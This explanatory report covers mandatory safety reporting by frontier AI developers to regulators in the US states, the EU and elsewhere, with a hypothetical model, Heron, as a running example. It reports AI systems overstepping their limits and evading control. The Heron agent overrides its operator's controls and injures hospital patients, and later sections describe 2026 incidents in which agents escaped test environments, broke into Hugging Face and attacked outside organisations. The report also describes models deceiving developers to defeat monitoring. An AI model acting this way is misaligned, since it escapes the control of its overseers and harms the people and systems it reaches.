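# Mandatory safety reporting by frontier AI developers to a government regulator

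## What does it mean to file safety information with a regulator?

Mandatory safety reporting is a legal duty on the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a government body how they test those models, how they guard against severe harm and what has gone wrong. Any document a company submits under this duty is a filing, whether or not the public sees it. The European Union's duties took effect in August 2025, and California and New York enacted theirs by the end of that year (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

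The laws target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at the leading edge of capability, and frontier developers, the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model, one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition uses "could" because most of the precautions have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. Lawmakers therefore need something they can measure early, and they have mostly settled on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. This is a crude proxy because, as the paper notes, better data or algorithms can produce a leading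 model with fewer operations.

The harms in view are very large ones. A model might let someone without training design and make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws well enough to cause a catastrophic cyberattack. Or its operators might lose control of it, because it deceives them or hides what it is doing. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that no deployed model had yet reached that level. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported a significant leap in cyber capabilities in Mythos, a model it had not yet released, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

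### What the developer knows

A developer trains the model, runs the tests, reads the logs and holds the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Outsiders see only the product. After release, they can learn a good deal from user complaints, independent research, journalism and competitors' analysis, but before release they have almost no information. Kwon and Casper argue that when a company uses a model only internally, regulators cannot reliably find out that the model exists, let alone what it can do.

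A developer's internal version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. Developers often keep "helpful-only" copies for research, which comply with any request, and they may let internal models write code on company servers or launch training runs, which no public chatbot can do. This is now ordinary practice. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code, and Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. Their paper also lists questions that only the developer can answer, including how long internal models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its monitors.

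A developer may know more about its model than anyone else, but it does not know everything. Specific abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and users keep finding new ones for years. Outsiders also find problems that insiders miss. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways past safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A filing will therefore leave out any danger that the developer has not found.

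### One model under four duties

A law can require a developer to publish information, file it with an agency, submit to an audit, or obtain a permit. An imaginary model called Heron helps show the differences. Its developer finishes training it in March. In April, engineers start using an unrestricted copy inside the company to write code. In May, testers find that this copy can guide a biology student through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Training the model to refuse blocks nearly all such requests, but a determined tester still succeeds in a few of every hundred attempts. The company plans to release Heron in July.

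Suppose the company's only duty is to publish. In July it posts a document on its website. It chooses the wording and will probably leave out the details of the pathogen tests and of the hole in the safeguards, because both would help an attacker. The regulator gets the same document on the same day as everyone else. Critics can object and customers can decline to use the model, but only the company can stop the release.

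If the company must file with a regulator, the document can be fuller, because it goes to officials in confidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail. The event that triggers the duty determines when the agency learns about Heron. If the law covers training or internal use, officials may know by April. If the duty begins at release, they find out in July, after three months of internal use. The public may learn nothing. The filing also doesn't give the agency power to hold Heron back. It needs a separate power for that, which it may have. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, when no federal filing duty was in force.

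In an audit, agency inspectors or an independent verifier check the company's claims for themselves by reading the logs, questioning staff and rerunning the tests. They might discover that the "few in every hundred" holds only for requests in English. Nuclear regulation makes extensive use of such checks, and Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. An auditor could refuse to vouch for the company's account of Heron, but the company could still release Heron in July unless the law attached some consequence to a bad audit.

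Under a permit, Heron has to wait if the agency is slow or understaffed, whereas under the other duties it would be released on schedule. Officials can refuse the permit, or grant it on condition that the company closes the hole first, much as a drug company may not sell a medicine until it has been properly tested. But a permit for release would not cover what the engineers have been doing since April. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of a separate licence for development partly for this reason, and partly because a thief can steal a model before its release.

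Legislators can combine these duties. A permit scheme will nearly always include filings, since officials need information to base their decisions on, but a country can require filings for decades without requiring permission. A duty to hand over evidence also does not oblige the developer to prove that its model is safe, which is an even heavier duty.

### Frameworks, model reports and incident reports

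Developers file three main kinds of document. A safety framework sets out the company's standing rules for all the models it trains. Heron's developer would have written its framework before March, stating how much biological capability triggers extra safeguards and how much should halt a release. A model report covers Heron alone. It gives the May test results, describes the refusal training, and explains why the company judged the remaining gap acceptable. An incident report covers a specific event. If someone steals Heron's weights in September, or an internal copy switches off its own monitoring, the company has to tell the authorities, usually within hours or days.

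Much of the value of these documents comes from comparing them. With only the framework, an official knows what the company promised. With the model report as well, the official can ask whether the company kept to its own thresholds, and a later incident report shows whether the reasoning held up. This works less well for models that are never released, because engineers may retrain and modify an internal model every week, which makes a report on it out of date. California and New York partly address this by requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, though Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines which changes require an update between quarters.

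### Where the idea came from

Anderljung and 23 co-authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim in their paper. They began their case for special rules with three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release. Rules that apply only to sensitive uses, such as policing or power grids, would miss much of this danger, because it may exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

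"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. It argued that an agency that does not understand an industry will regulate the wrong things, and that other industries already have to report to regulators. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934, for example, requires companies to disclose financial information in annual and quarterly reports. The paper also warned that a government store of frontier AI secrets would attract spies, and advised agencies to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people.

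Under the paper's proposal, governments could start on standards and reporting straight away, while still unsure how bad the problem was. The paper reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and said that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

### The 2023 executive order and the Commerce proposal

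The United States took that step within months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the White House's *EO 14110* (2024) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for roughly what others call frontier models. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, along with any measures taken to reduce the dangers found.

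Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

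The order required developers only to file information, and they did not need permission to train or release a model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the order also never obliged companies to run any specific evaluation. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance on red-team testing, a developer had to report the results of whatever relevant tests it had conducted, so one that had not tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such result to report.

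Congress had passed no AI reporting law, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information about industries the national defence depends on. Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, so some federal filing did occur. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require regular filings.

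Under the proposal, a company that planned within six months to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a large enough computing cluster, would notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS would treat the answers as confidential. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time, which is very little for firms of this size.

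Because of the statute behind it, the proposal's justification is almost entirely about defence: whether military suppliers could get good models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what adversaries might do with them. It addresses public safety mostly as part of defence. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) contrasted the proposal with companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which let them choose what to share and when. Under the proposal, BIS would have set the questions, backed by civil and criminal penalties. LawAI thought a court challenge unlikely and expected the reporting to last unless the next administration scrapped it.

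On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, ending the filing duty after less than fifteen months. The new order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), also required the directors of two of his policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to revise or rescind policies stemming from the Biden order (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

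The Commerce proposal never became a binding rule. AGORA's tracker entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as not finalised, but the copy consulted dates from November 2024. Better evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service, which in July 2026 described federal AI policy as largely voluntary and left it to Congress to consider whether to require testing before release. It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal, but this hardly matters because the order that called for it has been revoked. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act or the older executive order that delegated the Act's powers to Commerce.

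The federal government has since partly reversed course. After the debut of Mythos, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a move CIO Dive called a "striking about-face". The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. Companies may decline, and the order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). By then, compulsory filing had passed to the states, beginning with California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

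## What must developers file in California, New York and Illinois?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. He then commissioned a report from academics and policy experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Most of what developers must file in any of the three states therefore matches what California requires.

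### Who SB 53 covers

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

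Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a slightly odd test, because a well-funded start-up can spend billions on training before it sells much, and so escape the heavier duties.

The disclosures centre on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer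 or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count as a contribution.

### What goes on the developer's website

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. Another topic is the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

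California lets each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards, and can fine a developer that breaks its own rules. This gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise little. Developers must explain changes to their frameworks, which makes it awkward to weaken a promise later but doesn't stop them from writing a vague framework in the first place.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a "transparency report". A smaller frontier developer's report is a short list of facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The "system cards" that leading companies already publish meet the requirement if they contain this information. Developers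 may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers publish the framework and the release report on their websites rather than filing them with the state. State officials see the same versions as the public, and SB 53 gives no agency an express right to demand the redacted passages.

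### What goes to the state

In California, developers file with the Office of Emergency Services (OES). Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. Within OES, only staff with a specific need may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

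Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether internal use was involved. The public can also report incidents, but OES only has to review the developers' reports.

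The GovBuddy text recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

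SB 53's definition leaves out some serious incidents. Developers don't have to report the theft of a leading model's weights if nobody is hurt. The definition also excludes a model that escapes control and does $200 million of damage without injuring anyone, unless the model deceived its developer in the process.

Under SB 53, a violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. Violations include failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, departing from the framework, and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must report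 incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

The law gives OES no power to delay or stop a release, whatever the filings contain.

### How internal-use assessments became confidential

For most of the summer of 2025, the bill would have made internal-use assessments public. The 8 July version required a large developer to publish on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. The developer could choose the schedule and redact sensitive passages.

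Amendments dated 5 September replaced this with confidential summaries for OES. In its analysis for the 11 September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee listed the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It added that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the week before. Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

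Confidentiality lets a developer write more frankly about how an internal model might evade its monitors, but the amendment also replaced the assessment with a summary. Under SB 53, the regulator receives the kind of summary that Charnock and colleagues wanted for the public, who receive neither the summary nor the assessment.

The July draft had counted any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical incident, and loss of control counted if it damaged property. The September amendments added the requirement of death or injury. They also removed a yearly independent audit that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill became stricter in one respect, as the threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to more than 50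 in the final law.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR's comparison of the state laws, which was updated in July 2026, lists two main differences from California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must be more detailed. The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which mostly supervises banks and insurers.

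The department can also make rules under the Act, which may prove the more important difference. If the first filings contain too little to be useful, New York could require more without a new statute. In California, OES can make rules only to accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered, but the final law only lets California's Department of Technology send recommendations to the Legislature.

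Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

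From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the scheme's costs. This is closer to registering a business than to getting a permit. According to Skadden, the statement identifies the developer and gives points of contact, and the developer renews it each year. It does not assess safety. A developer that operates without a statement, or puts false information in it, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which a large developer could easily pay.

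Illinois also kept the audit that California dropped. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to whatever it reasonably needs, but may require it to read the material on the company's premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and describes any material departures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report online and send the redacted copy to the state, which may ask to see the original.

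METR stresses that the audit checks procedure. An auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe to find that a company fully followed its framework.

Illinois's framework requirement also takes effect in 2028, while the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections begin in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models everywhere. Federal law could still displace that standard.

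### Heron in 2028

The imaginary model Heron shows how the duties work together. Suppose that its developer is large, that nobody has amended the three laws, and that the year is 2028, when all of them apply in full. The developer has published its framework online and filed its Illinois disclosure statement. Engineers start using Heron internally on 3 April. In May, testers discover its skill with pathogens, and the company trains it to refuse requests for help with them. The company files its internal-use summary on 30 June and releases Heron on 12 July.

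At 9 a.m. on 5 September, the company learns that a Heron agent at a hospital has overridden its operator's controls and injured two patients. Others are still in danger, so the company has until 9 a.m. the next day to alert a suitable authority, most likely the local police. The states receive the following.

| Event | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use from 3 April | Confidential risk summary on 30 June | Risk summary on 30 June | Risk summary on 30 June |
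| Release on 12 July | No filing; report on the company's website | No filing; report on the company's website | No filing; report on the company's website |
| Injuries discovered on 5 September | Incident report by 20 September | Incident report by 9 a.m. on 8 September | Incident report by 9 a.m. on 8 September |
| Yearly audit | No audit | No audit | Redacted report within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

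California might not hear of Heron until 30 June, nearly three months after engineers began using it and less than two weeks before its release. Even then, the summary might leave out the pathogen tests, because it only has to cover risks from internal use, such as a model sabotaging the company's own systems. The danger in May was mainly that a member of the public would misuse Heron after release. That finding belongs in the July report on the company's website, where the company can redact it. California therefore requires the company to publish what is arguably the most alarming fact about Heron but not to file it with the state, which could end up with no confidential account of the tests.

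If someone had instead stolen Heron's weights in September, and nobody had yet been harmed, OES would have received no report. SB 53 would have let the developer decide whether to warn the FBI or tell the press. New York and Illinois probably would have received no report either, because their definitions are nearly identical to California's.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, but there was still little public evidence of what it had produced. OES must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only from 1 January 2027. The internal-use summaries are secret. Outsiders can read the frameworks and release reports but cannot compare them with what the companies told the state.

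*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check the claims. The report calls this a critical first step, but argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

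The writers have ties to SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group whose report SB 53 was meant to implement and has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at OES. If anything, these ties make their worry about incident reporting more persuasive, because they had good reason to present the law as a success.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, is more approving. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't show whether developers have complied.

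SB 53's weak point is verifying compliance. Two months after Newsom signed the law, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that it offered "no systematic way to verify compliance" and left enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model, but the statute supports its criticism. OES can read what developers file but has no express power to inspect a company or order a test, so California currently relies mostly on trusting developers.

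The incident rules had their first hard test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents had coordinated and got around security controls. Nobody seems to have been physically hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and whether a cybersecurity test that went wrong was "designed to elicit" such behaviour.

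Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53 in 2025, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold for a report. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the summary of her new bill, attributes much of what is known about recent loss-of-control incidents to voluntary company disclosures. If the law doesn't clearly cover an event of this size, its definition of a reportable incident needs rewriting.

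On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to prepare recommendations on stronger measures: compulsory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two other California laws create a voluntary class of state-approved AI verifiers and, from 2029, a compulsory register of AI auditors, but neither obliges a developer to submit to an audit.

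### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. It would amend several parts of SB 53 that have looked weak.

The bill would cover more developers by lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, according to *RTFB*, a close reading of the text (Mowshowitz, 2026). The heaviest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that have no sales.

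The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, and one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release. Catastrophic risk would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

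AB 1 would also have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, so officials would no longer depend entirely on the company's own summary. OES could issue emergency orders, which Newsweek reports could suspend a model's training, use or release. A developer could still release a model without waiting for approval, unless the state stepped in to stop it.

Heron's developer would have to complete a risk assessment before engineers began working with the model on 3 April, and a state evaluator could ask in May about the pathogen tests. After the hospital incident, the developer would have to warn that patients were still in danger by 10 a.m. on 5 September. Its incident report would be due to California by 9 a.m. on 6 September, two weeks sooner than under SB 53.

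The California Department of Justice is a co-sponsor of AB 1, and Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, though he expects it to need technical fixes. A companion bill, SB 27, would add monthly public reports on how developers divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers. Both bills are still proposals. Moses says California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To start sooner, AB 1 would probably need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote.

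## What must developers submit in the European Union, China and South Korea?

A developer that releases a model in California publishes its main safety findings on its own website, where it can redact them. If it releases the same model in the European Union, it will normally send those findings in full to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. China also requires companies to submit safety documents before launch, though mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. South Korea requires developers of the very largest models to submit filings, but this requirement may not yet have applied to anyone.

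### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries this risk. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and the duties don't depend on the developer's revenue. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

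According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against hackers and physical intruders. The harms covered include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California's law leaves out the last two and sets a minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which has no equivalent in the EU.

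These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on what a developer must hand over. Developers must report serious incidents and keep technical documents that officials can request. The practice of filing a full safety assessment at release comes from the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

### What the Code's signatories send

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. A signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework covers most of the same topics as California's, including how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and who in the company is responsible for it. The public may see less than in California, because a signatory only has to publish a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess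 or reduce the risks.

Before putting a model on the EU market, the signatory must also prepare a model report for the AI Office. It contains:

- a description of the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation
- a justification for treating its systemic risks as acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the reasoning would stop holding
- an account of how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, with the results of its evaluations
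- the reports of independent outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using any
- the safety and security measures in place
- any developments that have materially changed the risks.

The justification is the most demanding item. In California, Heron's developer could report that its refusal training still fails in a few of every hundred attempts without saying whether that is acceptable. The AI Office would expect the developer to explain why that rate is low enough for a model that can guide a student towards a pathogen. The developer would also have to name what could overturn that judgment, such as a new way of getting past the safeguards.

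The company still chooses the criteria for what is acceptable, though the Code limits this freedom somewhat. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need to use methods that are at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They should also engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Code recommends giving those evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release.

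The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days after release if it has already sent an interim version with the justification. Officials could therefore receive the complete evidence on Heron in early August, three weeks after its launch on 12 July. A company must then update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

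### Incident deadlines

The Code sets four deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must cover the root cause, the chain of events and what the developer has done in response.

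If someone stole Heron's weights, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had been hurt. California might never receive a report of such a theft. For the two injured hospital patients, the EU deadline would be 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Code's tracking and reporting duties apply throughout a model's life, not only during its deployment.

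### Companies that have not signed

A company that stays out of the Code, most prominently Meta, has the same four duties under the Act, but it must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It doesn't have to produce a model report, though it would probably write something similar.

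Regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, according to CSET. Officials can revise that assumption, because the Act reserves a formal legal presumption for companies that follow official European technical standards. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that haven't signed the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. He argues that visibly treating the two groups differently would give more companies a reason to sign.

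### What the Commission can do with a filing

For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce developers' duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

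EU officials have unusually broad power to test models. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let them ask for a model's source code, its weights and every level of access the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see how they test the model. California's officials have no comparable power to check what a developer tells them.

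Under the same rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

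*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's main tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office relies on dialogue partly because it has few staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. A 60-member panel of independent scientists now advises the office, but advisers can't replace full-time staff who read model reports and rerun tests.

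The EU has also been amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its best-known change delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring. When Christoph wrote in May 2026, negotiators had not finished, but the draft did not change the duties and powers for general-purpose models. Enforcement then began on schedule in August. The package doesn't seem to have weakened the filing duties, though it was set to give an already stretched office more systems to supervise.

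### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Several incidents in 2026 exposed this exemption as a weakness, because they all happened during developers' internal tests. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In July, as described earlier, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies.

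OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin's article, draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) for this account. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

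By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so it hasn't yet accused either company of breaking the law.

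The companies have a respectable legal defence. Besides the exemption for testing, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is not yet on the market.

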